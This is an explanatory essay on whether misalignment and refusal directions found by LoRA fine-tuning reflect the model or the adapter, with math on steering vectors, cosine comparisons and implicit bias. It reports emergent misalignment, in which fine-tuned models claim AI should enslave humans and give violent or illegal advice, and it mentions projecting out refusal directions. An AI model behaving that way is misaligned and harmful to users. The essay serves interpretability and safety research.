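# Do behavior directions found by fine-tuning come from the model or from the adapter?

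## What is a behavior direction, and how does an adapter enter into it?

A behavior direction is a vector in a language model's activation space. Adding or removing it changes how strongly the model shows some trait, such as refusing requests or giving harmful advice. Activations are the numbers a model computes between reading its input text and producing the next word. One common way to find a behavior direction is to fine-tune the model, or train it a little further, on examples of the trait and then look at what changed. Researchers usually train an adapter instead of the whole model. An adapter is a small set of trainable parameters added to a pretrained model, whose original weights stay fixed. Researchers often pick the smallest adapter that still produces the trait, since a small change is easier to study than one spread over billions of weights.

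An adapter that can learn only one direction will produce one direction whatever the model is like inside. So how much of the vector comes from the pretrained model and the training data, and how much comes from the adapter's form and its effect on gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure that trains the adapter? Most of the direct evidence is about one behavior, emergent misalignment, in a few open-weight models, and it may not apply to other traits.

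### The residual stream

A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each token position it keeps a running vector called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this vector as the sum of the token's embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions, and an MLP, a small network that works on each position separately. Both take a linear projection of the residual stream as input and add their output back to the stream.

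Since layers only add to the stream, a vector that one layer writes stays there until a later layer cancels it, and any later layer can read it with one linear projection. That makes a direction a natural place to look for a trait. Single coordinates are a worse place because, as Elhage and colleagues note, rotating the whole space and adjusting every matrix that touches it to match would leave the model's behavior unchanged.

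A behavior direction is usually computed by subtracting one average activation from another. For refusal, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) averages activations at one fixed token position over prompts the model should decline, then subtracts the average at that position over benign prompts. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the same subtraction for personality traits, under the name persona vectors, with contrasting responses generated from only a written description of the trait.

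Any two piles of text have different averages, so the subtraction always produces something. The vector still has to pass a test. Scale it to length one, call it r, and let x be the residual stream at some token. There are two standard interventions:

- adding the direction: x becomes x + αr, where α sets the strength
- projecting it out: x becomes x − (x·r)r, which leaves no component along r

Adding a direction tests whether it is enough to produce the trait, and projecting it out tests whether the trait depends on it. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, ran both tests on Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. They took a misalignment direction from one checkpoint and added it to another that shared only pretraining with the first, and 2.83% of the answers were broadly misaligned. Random directions gave about 1.1%, because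 almost any large addition does some damage. In a model fine-tuned on openly harmful advice, projecting out the model's own misalignment direction cut the misalignment rate from 21% to 10%, so the direction contributes to the misalignment, but about half remains without it.

### LoRA, and what happens at rank 1

Most of the adapters in this literature are LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced to make fine-tuning cheap. Take a pretrained weight matrix W with d outputs and k inputs. Full fine-tuning can change every entry of it. LoRA freezes W and trains two thin matrices whose product is the weight update ΔW:

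W + ΔW = W + sBA

Here B is d by r, A is r by k, and s is a fixed scale. The update's rank, which is the number of independent directions it contains, is at most r. For one of the 12,288-by-12,288 attention matrices in GPT-3, full fine-tuning trains about 151 million numbers, while a rank-1 LoRA trains 24,576. Hu and colleagues guessed that the change a model needs for a new task has low rank anyway, and found that a rank of one or two was enough for GPT-3 on the tasks they tried.

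LoRA starts A at random values and B at zero, so their product is zero and the model begins unchanged. Because B is zero, the first training step can change only B, and A's random values limit which input directions the adapter can respond to after that step. LoRA scales the product by s = α/r, where α is a constant the experimenter picks. A later variant, rank-stabilized LoRA, uses α/√r. With r = 32 and α = 64, the first rule gives a scale of 2 and the second gives about 11.3, so two adapters with the same listed settings can train quite differently.

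The adapter's correction depends on the input x only through Ax, which is r numbers. *SOS-LoRA* (2026) notes that two inputs with the same Ax therefore get exactly the same correction, however different they are otherwise. The output is similarly limited, because the correction is always a weighted sum of the r columns of B.

At rank 1 both limits are at their tightest. B is a single column b, A is a single row a, and the adapter's contribution becomes

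ΔWx = s(a·x)b

If W is one of the matrices that write to the residual stream (the attention output projection or the MLP's down-projection), the adapter adds a multiple of b to the stream at every token, and the input determines only the size and sign of that multiple. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) therefore call a the read vector and b the write vector in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*. Flipping the signs of both vectors leaves the adapter unchanged, so the sign of b can be interpreted only after checking the sign of a·x on real text. Their adapters are on the MLP's up-projection, whose output does not go directly into the stream, so they multiply b by the down-projection matrix to get a residual-stream direction. This is an approximation in an MLP with a gate between the two matrices, since the gate rescales the entries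 of b differently at each token.

So b looks a lot like a steering vector, which is a fixed vector added to activations to change behavior. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) train one such vector per layer and add it identically at every token. They describe LoRA as a set of "adaptive steering vectors" because its push depends on the input. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) likewise describes a steering vector as close to tuning a single bias term, while LoRA acts on a component's input. Full fine-tuning has neither restriction, and its push can point in a different direction for every input.

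The dependence on the input probably shouldn't be ignored, because an adapter's effect can come from when it pushes as well as from the direction it pushes in, and b alone captures only the direction. In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) put 448 rank-1 adapters in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, one on each of the seven weight matrices in every layer, and trained them on 1,000 worked solutions from a reasoning model. The adapters recovered 73 to 90% of the gain from full fine-tuning on three reasoning benchmarks. The scalars a·x were about as interpretable as ordinary MLP neurons, and some rose on mathematical symbols or on the word "Wait". But when Ward and colleagues tried the adapter directions as steering vectors, the results were inconclusive, and the pushes had to be more than 50 times the normal size to have much effect.

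### Three vectors that go by the same name

When a paper reports "the direction" from a fine-tuned model, it may mean any of three objects.

A weight-read vector comes from the parameters alone. At rank 1 it is b. At higher rank it is either a column of B or the top singular vector of ΔW, which is the output direction in which the update acts most strongly. This kind of vector depends most on the adapter's form, since the rank limits how many can exist. Above rank 1, a single column of B is also not well defined, because replacing B and A with BM and M⁻¹A, for any invertible r-by-r matrix M, can change the columns without changing the update. Singular vectors avoid this problem, and they can also be used after full fine-tuning, where there is no B. However, which inputs occur in practice can't be determined from the parameters, so a weight-read vector can look large but rarely be active.

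An added vector is a component's output with the adapter minus its output without it, measured while the model runs on text. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) computed this vector at 40 tokens from two unrelated passages, using an adapter on a single layer of the open-weight model Gemma 3 12B, and found that the 40 vectors nearly all lay along one line. With a rank-1 adapter, this would follow from algebra alone and would not be evidence about the model. But this adapter had rank 64, so it could have used up to 64 independent directions. The rank limit therefore did not force the result, although training may still have favored a single direction.

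A mean-difference direction is the fine-tuned model's average activations on responses that show the trait minus its average activations on responses that do not. It differs from activation drift, which is the change in a model's average activations on fixed text after fine-tuning. Of the three directions, the mean-difference direction is the least exposed to the adapter. No formula confines it to the columns of B, and it can also be computed after full fine-tuning or in a model nobody has fine-tuned. The adapter can still affect it, though. If the adapter pushes harder along b while the model is giving harmful answers, some of b ends up in the difference. The training method also affects which answers end up in the harmful set. A successful steering test does not settle which vector is the right one. Drake and Eberstadt built a second misalignment vector in the instruct model before any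 fine-tuning of their own. It overlapped only modestly with their first, yet steering with either one induced broad misalignment.

### Emergent misalignment and its datasets

Most of these experiments study emergent misalignment, which is broad harmful behavior that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow harmful dataset. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security hole and did not mention it. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began to assert that AI should enslave humans and to give violent or illegal advice in response to questions unrelated to code. On a set of selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original GPT-4o's. With GPT-4.1, the figure was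 about 50%.

Two of Betley and colleagues' controls, which matter for anyone looking for a direction, did not produce the effect. One used secure code, and the other used the same insecure code but had the user ask for it, for example to teach a class. The insecure code alone evidently does not cause the effect. To score answers, they ask the model eight open-ended questions and have another model rate each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer usually counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 on alignment and at least 50 on coherence.

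Open-weight models give misaligned answers much less often on this dataset, around 5% of the time for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. This makes the geometry harder to measure, because 800 sampled answers would include only about 40 from which to compute the misaligned average.

The other standard dataset, bad medical advice, contains 7,049 answers to health questions, each recommending something harmful, and has a matched set of good answers as a control. Turner, Soligo and colleagues released it in 2025 along with datasets of risky financial advice and extreme-sports recommendations. Fine-tuning on these three datasets produced misalignment rates of up to 40%. Drake and Eberstadt call this kind of data overt because the harm is evident from the text, and they call insecure code covert because its text never signals harm.

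Nearly everyone has studied these datasets through LoRA. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) uses two typical set-ups, one with a single rank-1 adapter (α = 256) and one with rank-32 adapters on all target matrices (α = 64). *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) uses only LoRA. This is reasonable given the resources full fine-tuning needs at this size, but it leaves LoRA's own contribution largely untested.

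### The counterfactual

The question is then how the direction would change if we kept the pretrained model and the data fixed but used another parameterization, meaning another formula for turning trainable parameters into a change in the model. The alternatives include full fine-tuning, a bare steering vector, LoRA at another rank, and DoRA, which trains the length of each weight vector separately from its direction. If the direction stays the same under all of them, it probably comes from the model and the data. Drake and Eberstadt came close to running this experiment. They compared LoRA with full fine-tuning, using the same starting weights and the same 6,000 insecure-code examples, and found 3.4% misaligned answers after LoRA and 0.3% after full fine-tuning, so the choice of method can matter a great deal.

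It is hard to hold everything else fixed when comparing LoRA with full fine-tuning. If G is the gradient for the full matrix W, then the gradient for B is sGAᵀ and the gradient for A is sBᵀG, so the same learning rate moves the model by different amounts under the two methods. The effect is substantial. In more than 3,000 experiments for *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants*, He, Ye and colleagues (2026) found LoRA and its variants more sensitive to the learning rate than to their other settings.

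A change of parameterization can act in two ways. It can put some updates out of reach, which is a limit on expressivity. Or it can leave them in reach and make training less likely to arrive there, which is implicit bias: the tendency of a training procedure to pick some solutions over others that fit the data equally well, with no explicit penalty. Li, Zhang and Giannakis (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models*, write down two problems that help to pull these apart:

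- minimize the loss over all ΔW of rank at most r
- minimize the loss over all B and A, with ΔW = BA

Both allow exactly the same updates, since every matrix of rank at most r can be written as a product of this kind. If gradient methods reach different updates for the two, a difference in expressivity cannot be the reason.

At the ranks people use, adapters are limited in what they can express. A rank-1 adapter cannot push in one direction on medical questions and in an unrelated direction on code, and a fixed steering vector also cannot vary its strength. When Sinii and colleagues trained a small Qwen model by reinforcement learning on grade-school math problems, accuracy rose from 29% to 80% with steering vectors, to 85% with rank-4 LoRA and to 86% with full fine-tuning. *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation* (2023) proves that adapters whose rank is half the model's width can turn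 one transformer with random weights exactly into another, if the bias terms are also tuned. For Qwen2.5-32B, which is 5,120 wide, that means rank 2,560, far above the usual 32. The theorem proves that such adapters exist, but not that gradient descent would find them.

Low rank limits how many directions an adapter can push along, but a rank-1 adapter on a matrix that writes to the stream can still use any direction b. It must use the same b for every training example, which may favor a general direction.

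Raising the rank r can help separate the effects of limited expressivity and implicit bias, provided that training uses the extra rank. A difference from full fine-tuning that comes from limited expressivity should vanish once the rank is high enough, while one that comes from implicit bias could remain even at full rank. *A Rank Stabilization Scaling Factor for Fine-Tuning with LoRA* (2023) shows that under the standard scale α/r, gradients collapse as r grows, and high-rank adapters learn so slowly that they do no better than very low-rank ones. With that scale, a direction may stay the same from rank 1 to rank 64 simply because training never used the extra rank.

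## When do two extracted vectors count as the same direction?

To compare two adapters, a researcher extracts a vector under each one and checks whether the vectors match. One test is their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Another is to steer a model with each vector and compare the behavior. The two tests can disagree, because vectors that point in quite different directions may have the same effect.

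### Different vectors with the same effect

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, make this argument with a little linear algebra. Let h be the activations at one layer, d numbers in all, and let o(h) be the logits, the scores the model computes for every possible next token. If one adds a steering vector v at a small strength α, then

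o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + αJv

Here J is the Jacobian, a matrix of slopes that gives the rate at which each logit changes with each activation. Now take a vector n with Jn = 0. Then

J(v + n) = Jv + Jn = Jv

so v and v + n change the logits equally, to first order. The same goes for v + 2n or v − 10n. All such vectors n make up the null space of J, whose dimension is d minus the rank of J. If it contains anything besides zero, infinitely many vectors match v, and output data can't single out one of them.

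This argument requires n to be in the null space of J for every prompt that matters, since J changes from prompt to prompt. It also requires J to have a nonzero null space. But J has about 50,000 rows, one per token in the vocabulary, and only a few thousand columns, so it could easily have full column rank, in which case no nonzero n would qualify. In practice, the argument is about directions that barely change the logits.

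Venkatesh and Kurapath expect the logits to ignore many directions, because they found that activations vary along only a few. Over 200 prompts, they counted at most 63 directions of variation out of 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and at most 139 out of 2,048 in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. But with one activation per prompt, 200 prompts can't show more than 199 directions of variation in any model. Their reasoning also assumes that the logits ignore the directions along which activations rarely vary, which they acknowledge they did not check. Pushing an activation along one of those directions could still have a large effect.

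### How good is the experimental evidence?

Their experiments cover five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait, they computed v at the middle layer as the average activation difference over 50 pairs of contrasting prompts. They then added a random orthogonal vector to v, steered with the sum on 100 new prompts, and scored the answers with pretrained classifiers. They measured the change in Cohen's d, which is the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation, and treated the vectors as equivalent if the change was below 0.2. The average change was about 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen.

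These numbers are hard to interpret without the size of the perturbation relative to v. The added vector had length 1, but Venkatesh and Kurapath do not report the length of v, which was not normalized after the subtraction. If v had length 10, the addition would turn it by about 6 degrees, too little to expect the answers to change.

An appendix has a fairer test, in which the added orthogonal vector is as long as v. Adding it moved the next-token logits 85 to 105% as far as v itself had on Qwen, and 54 to 84% as far on Llama. A vector in the null space would not have moved them at all. Venkatesh and Kurapath stress that adding the orthogonal vector moved the logits only 0.47 to 0.73 times as far as replacing v with a random vector of the same length. But a ratio of about 0.71 would be expected even if the model responded equally to every direction, because replacing a vector with an orthogonal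 one of equal length is a move of √2 lengths, while adding one is a move of a single length. Qwen's ratios are all between 0.67 and 0.73.

One possible reply is that a trait score may stay the same while the logits change, because a random perturbation has no consistent effect on formality or sentiment. That is plausible, and it would still mean that trait scores don't uniquely determine the vector. But it is a weaker claim than the null-space one, because the outputs differ.

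A second experiment compared v with a vector from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction of greatest variance in the activations. The cosines between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to +0.32, but Cohen's d between the answers steered with each stayed below 0.27 for all ten combinations of trait and model. The most striking case seems to be sentiment in Llama, where the vectors pointed in partly opposite directions (cosine −0.54) but d was only 0.19.

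However, PCA leaves the sign of its vector arbitrary. If the PCA vectors had strongly affected the traits, some of them should have shifted a trait in the wrong direction and produced a large difference. A simpler explanation is that neither vector had much effect at the strength used. Venkatesh and Kurapath say that steering reliably shifted the traits, but they only plot the trait scores as curves and give no effect size for steered against unsteered answers. In a further test, some differences for truthfulness and agreeableness reached about 0.7, even on prompts of the same kind as those used to compute v. They attribute this to noisy classifiers, but Cohen's d divides by the standard deviation, so noise should make d smaller.

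The algebra holds, then, but these experiments do not establish how large the set of equivalent vectors is in a real model.

### What inert parts do to a cosine

Suppose two methods find the same useful component u, of length 1, and each adds an inert part of its own:

v₁ = u + n₁ and v₂ = u + n₂

Let n₁ and n₂ have length k and be orthogonal to u and to each other. The inner product of v₁ and v₂ is 1, and each has squared length 1 + k², so their cosine is 1/(1 + k²). If the inert parts are twice as long as u, the cosine is 0.2, and if they are five times as long, it is about 0.04, even though the two vectors have the same first-order effect in both cases.

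The cosine between two random vectors in d dimensions is typically around 1/√d, or 0.014 in a model as wide as Qwen2.5-32B. A cosine of 0.04 is therefore above chance, but most readers would think it means the vectors have nothing in common.

Two vectors can also have a high cosine similarity but opposite effects on a trait. For example, let v₁ = m + u and v₂ = m − u, where u raises the trait and m has no effect on it. If m is orthogonal to u and five times as long, the cosine similarity is 24/26, or about 0.92, although v₁ raises the trait and v₂ lowers it.

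Inert parts also affect steering tests that match vectors by length. If a vector's inert part is five times as long as u, scaling the vector to length 1 leaves only about 0.2 of u in it, so it will look weaker than a vector with no inert part. Increasing the steering strength helps only to a point, because transformers rescale the residual stream before each block, and a large enough push along any direction then shrinks everything else.

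### Gradient descent and averaging treat inert parts differently

When a linear model that predicts w·x for each input x is fit by gradient descent on squared error, every step adds a multiple of some training input to w. If w starts at zero, it therefore remains a weighted sum of training inputs, as the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) shows by induction. It never gains a component orthogonal to all of them, and such a component would not change any training prediction. When many values of w fit the data perfectly, gradient descent from zero finds the shortest one, a standard result that *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018) takes as its starting point. From any other start, it finds the solution closest to where it began, as *Direction Matters* (2020) explains, so any component of the initial w that is orthogonal to the training inputs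 is still there after training.

This is implicit bias in its simplest form, and it carries over to a trained steering vector as long as J stays roughly constant. If e is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits, then the gradient with respect to v is Jᵀe. Its inner product with any n in the null space is

n·(Jᵀe) = (Jn)·e = 0

so plain gradient descent from zero adds no inert part to v.

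The result can fail with Adam and its variants, which most fine-tuning uses, because they divide each coordinate's step by the recent size of that coordinate's gradient. Suppose the output is v₁ + 2v₂, where v₁ and v₂ are now the two coordinates of a single vector, and the target is 5. Plain gradient descent from zero moves along (1, 2) and stops at (1, 2). Adam moves both coordinates equally and stops near (1.67, 1.67). Both solutions fit perfectly. Their difference, (0.67, −0.33), does not change the output and comes entirely from the optimizer.

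A mean-difference direction contains everything that differs on average between the two sets of responses. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) models an activation as a sum of three terms: an intended concept times its direction, an unwanted concept times its direction, and noise. Averaging removes the noise, but if the unwanted concept is more common in one set, its direction stays in the difference. For example, if misaligned answers tend to be shorter, the vector will include a component for length, even if that component has no effect on misalignment.

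A trained steering vector and a mean-difference direction could have a low cosine similarity even if the model uses the same component of both. The comparison between adapters should therefore use one extraction method throughout.

A linear probe, a classifier trained to detect the trait from activations, can give weight to a dimension just because doing so cancels noise in other dimensions. In two-dimensional simulations, *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) shows that rescaling or rotating the noise turns the probe's weights away from the true concept direction, while an estimate based on how the activations change with the concept stays aligned with it. The noise in these simulations was unrelated to the concept, which favors methods that use averaging.

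Probes are also less stable than the difference of class means. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained each probe five times, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time, and compared the two least similar versions. Their median cosine was 0.82 in a Llama model and 0.84 in a Qwen model, while the difference of class means reached 0.99 in both. An experimenter who compared adapters by their probe weights could therefore see the cosine fall 0.15 or more below 1 even if the adapters were identical. But the 0.99 shows only that the difference of means is repeatable, along with any unwanted concept it contains.

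### Raw and whitened cosine

The raw cosine between two vectors depends on the coordinates of the activation space, which training does not fully fix. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, show this for the last layer, where the model's next-word probabilities depend on its final activations λ and each word's output vector γ only through the inner products λ·γ. Multiplying every γ by an invertible matrix M and every λ by the inverse transpose of M leaves all the probabilities the same but generally changes the cosines. For example, the output vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal, but if M stretches the first axis threefold, they become (3, 1) and (3, −1), with a cosine of 0.8. A rotation, which Elhage and colleagues discuss for the residual stream, would not change the cosine.

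Activations also tend to vary far more along some axes than others. Two mean-difference directions can both have large components along a high-variance axis for reasons that have nothing to do with the trait, and this raises their cosine. Whitening corrects for it by rescaling the space so that activations vary equally in every direction. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, the whitened cosine of a and b is

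aᵀΣ⁻¹b / √(aᵀΣ⁻¹a · bᵀΣ⁻¹b)

Whitening can greatly reduce the cosine between two directions. Drake and Eberstadt extracted one misalignment direction from a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice and another from a model fine-tuned on extreme-sports advice. Whitening reduced their cosine from 0.57 to 0.04. A drop of this size would occur if the two directions shared one axis and were otherwise orthogonal, and the standard deviation of activations were about 5.6 times as large along the shared axis as along the others. The cosine between the misalignment directions from the base and instruct versions of Qwen2.5-32B fell less, from about 0.80 to 0.31.

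Treating the whitened similarity as the true one would be a mistake because, according to *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, whitening makes nearly everything look orthogonal in a high-dimensional space. In the paper's tests, words for joy showed no negative relation to sadness after whitening. Categories made of random words had the same tidy geometry as real ones, as did an untrained model's output vectors.

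That objection concerns a different covariance matrix, the one Park and colleagues compute from the output vectors of the whole vocabulary. *Concepts Whisper* (2026) also found no measurable benefit from using that matrix to align representations across languages in 17 models. Drake and Eberstadt instead use the covariance of residual-stream activations within each class of response, and some of their overlaps remain after whitening. The directions from insecure code and bad medical advice have a whitened cosine of 0.27, well above the value for their control, a sentiment direction. Still, a whitened cosine near zero is weak evidence that two directions are unrelated. Whitening does not remove inert parts either, and it enlarges any that lie along low-variance axes.

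### Comparing subspaces and effects

When a method gives several directions, such as the 32 columns of B in a rank-32 LoRA, one can compare the subspaces they span. Let P and Q be matrices whose k orthonormal columns span the two subspaces. The overlap is the sum of the squared entries of PᵀQ, divided by k. It is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for orthogonal ones, and with k = 1 it is the squared cosine. It doesn't depend on which basis one picks for each subspace, which is useful because LoRA's individual columns are not well defined. Two random subspaces in d dimensions have an overlap of about k/d, or 0.006 for 32 directions in 5,120 dimensions. The measure's weakness is that it counts every direction equally. If one of the 32 directions produces the behavior and the other 31 do little, two adapters could share the 31, differ on the one that produces the behavior, and still score 0.97.

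The cosine between Jv₁ and Jv₂ would ignore inert parts, and it is 1 in the example of v₁ = u + n₁ and v₂ = u + n₂. A cruder version of this comparison is to steer with each vector and compare a single number, such as the misalignment rate. This tests what researchers care about, but the answer can change with the model that receives the vector.

Two vectors can seem to be the same direction when tested in one model but have different effects in another, as happened with two misalignment vectors that Drake and Eberstadt built. The first came from a model fine-tuned on insecure code, and the second from comparing the original instruct model's answers when told to be evil with its answers when told to be ethical. The raw cosine between the two was 0.35 to 0.55, depending on which training run produced the first, and the whitened cosine was 0.07 to 0.17. When added to the base model, the first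 vector produced 3.6% misaligned answers and the second 3.9%, against about 0.9% for random vectors. In the original instruct model, the second produced 11.5% misaligned answers, while the first, scaled to the same length, produced none in 800 answers.

Adding a vector and removing it can also lead to different conclusions about whether two vectors are the same direction. Projecting the insecure-code direction out of the model trained on bad medical advice did not remove the model's misalignment, but projecting out that model's own direction halved it.

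Two directions can have a cosine of zero at one layer and still affect each other. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found that projecting out one refusal direction can change how strongly an orthogonal one appears in later layers. It therefore proposes a stricter standard for independence, under which removing either direction must not change how strongly the other appears at any of the layers examined.

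### How similar are two runs of the same method?

Retraining an adapter with a new random seed, which sets things like its starting values and the order of the examples, changes the direction extracted from it. Drake and Eberstadt retrained LoRA adapters on insecure code with different seeds and found cosines of 0.75 to 0.84 between the resulting directions. We can't expect closer agreement than this in any comparison that involves a separately trained model, so a cosine of 0.75 between two methods might not reflect any difference between the methods.

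Sampling noise is not the main reason the similarity between directions falls below 1. Splitting one model's responses in half and computing a direction from each half gave a reliability of about 0.98, even though some directions came from as few as 38 misaligned answers. Error bars from resampling responses within one run would therefore be misleadingly narrow, and measuring the larger variation between runs requires training again.

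The ceiling is also partly artificial, because every direction came from answers to the same eight evaluation questions. The shared subject matter of those answers may raise the cosines. When Drake and Eberstadt built directions from the text of the three harmful-advice datasets instead, the whitened cosines with the insecure-code direction were only −0.05 to 0.14, and none of the new directions passed a steering test fixed in advance. The insecure-code direction still has some effect beyond the eight questions. On twenty other questions, it produced 6.3% misaligned answers in the base model, compared with 3.4% for a random vector.

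### Working out the adapter's share

With a cross-seed cosine and a cross-method cosine, one can make a rough estimate of how much of a direction the adapter supplied. Suppose that each extracted direction, scaled to length 1, is a sum of three orthogonal parts:

v = c + a + s

Here c is common to every method and seed, a is specific to the adapter, and s is specific to the training run. Suppose also that different adapters have orthogonal a's and different runs have orthogonal s's. The squared lengths of the three parts add up to 1, so each can be read as a share. Two runs of the same method have c and a in common, and two runs of different methods have only c. This gives

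- cross-seed cosine = |c|² + |a|²
- cross-method cosine = |c|²

In an invented example, the cross-seed cosine is 0.80 and the cross-method cosine is 0.60. The shared part is then 0.60, the adapter's part is 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20, and the seed's part is 1 − 0.80 = 0.20. If the cross-seed cosine could be anywhere from 0.75 to 0.84, as in Drake and Eberstadt's runs, the adapter's part could be from 0.15 to 0.24.

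The shared 0.60 cannot be attributed to the pretrained model alone, because both methods used the same training data, prompt format, evaluation questions and scoring rule. It also includes anything the two adapters have in common. LoRA and DoRA both use a low-rank product, so comparing only those two would count any bias from that product as shared. Full fine-tuning or a bare steering vector is a better comparison for detecting such a bias.

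The split between shared and adapter parts also depends on the assumption that the two adapters' parts are orthogonal. If their inner product is 0.10 instead, the same two cosines imply a shared part of 0.50 and an adapter part of 0.30. If the methods differ in learning rate or amount of training, the calculation includes the effect of that difference in the adapter part.

Existing measurements don't provide the numbers for this calculation. Drake and Eberstadt's insecure-code direction came from LoRA and their other three from full fine-tuning, so the dataset changed along with the method. They point out that their two most similar directions, code and medical advice, came from different methods, while financial and sports advice came from the same method and hardly overlap. This is some evidence that the method isn't the main influence on the geometry, but it doesn't give an adapter share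 for any one dataset.

These are also shares of squared length, which includes parts of the vector that have no effect on behavior. An adapter share of 0.20 could therefore produce a fifth of the misalignment, all of it or none. One test is to average the directions over many seeds for each method, subtract the average over all methods, and steer the model with what remains. If that vector affects behavior no more than a random vector of the same length, the adapter has changed the cosine but not the behavior.

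## What does gradient descent prefer when an update is a product of matrices?

LoRA trains two matrices, B and A, but the model uses only their product. Gradient descent on two factors tends to reach a matrix of lower rank than gradient descent on the matrix itself, even when the factors are large enough to produce any matrix. Most of the theory about this comes from matrix factorization, a simpler problem where the only thing to learn is one matrix W.

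It helps to split W into modes:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + ...

Each mode takes the input's component along a direction v, multiplies it by a strength σ called a singular value, and outputs the result along a direction u. The u's are orthogonal unit vectors, and so are the v's. The rank of W is the number of nonzero singular values. The nuclear norm is their sum, and the Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of their squares.

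### The minimum-nuclear-norm conjecture

Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017), in *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization*, tried to recover a hidden symmetric matrix X from far fewer measurements than it has entries. Each measurement was a weighted sum of the entries, so infinitely many matrices fit the data exactly. They wrote X as UUᵀ, made U the same size as X so that the rank was not limited, and ran gradient descent on U. With 300 measurements of a 50-by-50 matrix of rank 2, this recovered X well, as long as U started near zero and the steps were small.

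Gradient descent on X itself, starting from zero, ends at the solution with the smallest Frobenius norm, for the same reason that a linear model trained from zero ends at the shortest weight vector. The factorized runs instead ended close to the smallest possible nuclear norm. Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured that they would reach that minimum exactly in the limit as the step size and initialization approach zero.

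For example, suppose v₁ and v₂ in the earlier problem, v₁ + 2v₂ = 5, are the diagonal entries of a diagonal matrix W. Gradient descent on the entries themselves, starting from zero, finds (1, 2), which has rank 2. If each entry is instead the square of a trained number, gradient descent from a tiny start stops near (0, 2.5), which has rank 1 and the smallest sum of any nonnegative solution. With a larger start, such as 0.01 for both entries, training stops farther from that solution, at about (0.16, 2.42).

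Diagonal matrices are a special case because they commute, meaning the order of multiplication doesn't matter. Gunasekar and colleagues could prove the conjecture only for measurement matrices that commute, which random ones don't, and only when U starts at a small multiple of the identity.

### Why large singular values grow first

*Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (Arora, Hu and colleagues, 2019) gives reasons to doubt the conjecture. It shows that the same proof works for a product of three or more matrices, which would suggest that extra factors make no difference. But when the researchers tried to fill in a 100-by-100 matrix of rank 5 from a small number of its entries, three factors did better than two. Even with two factors, the solution had a larger nuclear norm than the minimum-nuclear-norm solution and a lower effective rank, which is a smoothed count of the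 singular values that matter. When many entries are observed, the lowest-rank solution also has the smallest nuclear norm, so those experiments can't distinguish a preference for low rank from a preference for small nuclear norm.

Arora and colleagues then worked out how each singular value changes during training. They assume gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. They also assume a balanced start, which for W = BA means BᵀB = AAᵀ. If W is a product of N matrices and G is the gradient of the loss with respect to W, then

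σ' = −N σ^(2 − 2/N) (uᵀGv)

where σ' is the rate of change of σ. The term uᵀGv says how much the loss would change if this mode grew, and it depends on the loss and the current W. The term in front of it comes from the parameterization. It equals 1 when W is trained directly (N = 1) and 2σ when W is a product of two matrices, so a mode with a small singular value grows slowly even if the loss would benefit from it.

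The two-factor case is easy to derive for the loss ½‖W − M‖², where M is the target. Here G = W − M, so gradient flow gives

B' = (M − W)Aᵀ and A' = Bᵀ(M − W)

Suppose the factors start lined up with the modes of M, so that each mode evolves on its own. Let b and a be the sizes of a mode in B and A, and let m be its singular value in M. Then σ = ab, and

- b' = a(m − σ)
- a' = b(m − σ)
- σ' = ab' + ba' = (a² + b²)(m − σ)

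The squares a² and b² grow at the same rate, 2ab(m − σ), so if a and b start equal they stay equal. Then a² + b² = 2σ, and

σ' = 2σ(m − σ)

Training W directly gives σ' = m − σ. The solutions are

- factorized, from a start of σ₀: σ = mσ₀ / (σ₀ + (m − σ₀)e^(−2mt))
- direct, from zero: σ = m(1 − e^(−t))

Take a target with two modes, m = 3 and m = 1, and start the factorized model at σ₀ = 0.01. At t = 1.2 the two methods have learned very different mixtures:

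| Training method | Mode with m = 3 | Mode with m = 1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factorized | 2.45 (82%) | 0.10 (10%) | about 24 to 1 |
| Direct | 2.10 (70%) | 0.70 (70%) | 3 to 1 |

The factorized model learns half of the larger mode by t = 0.95 and half of the smaller one by t = 2.30. Shrinking the starting value to 0.0001 delays these times to 1.72 and 4.61, which more than doubles the gap between them. If the starting value were exactly zero, neither mode would grow.

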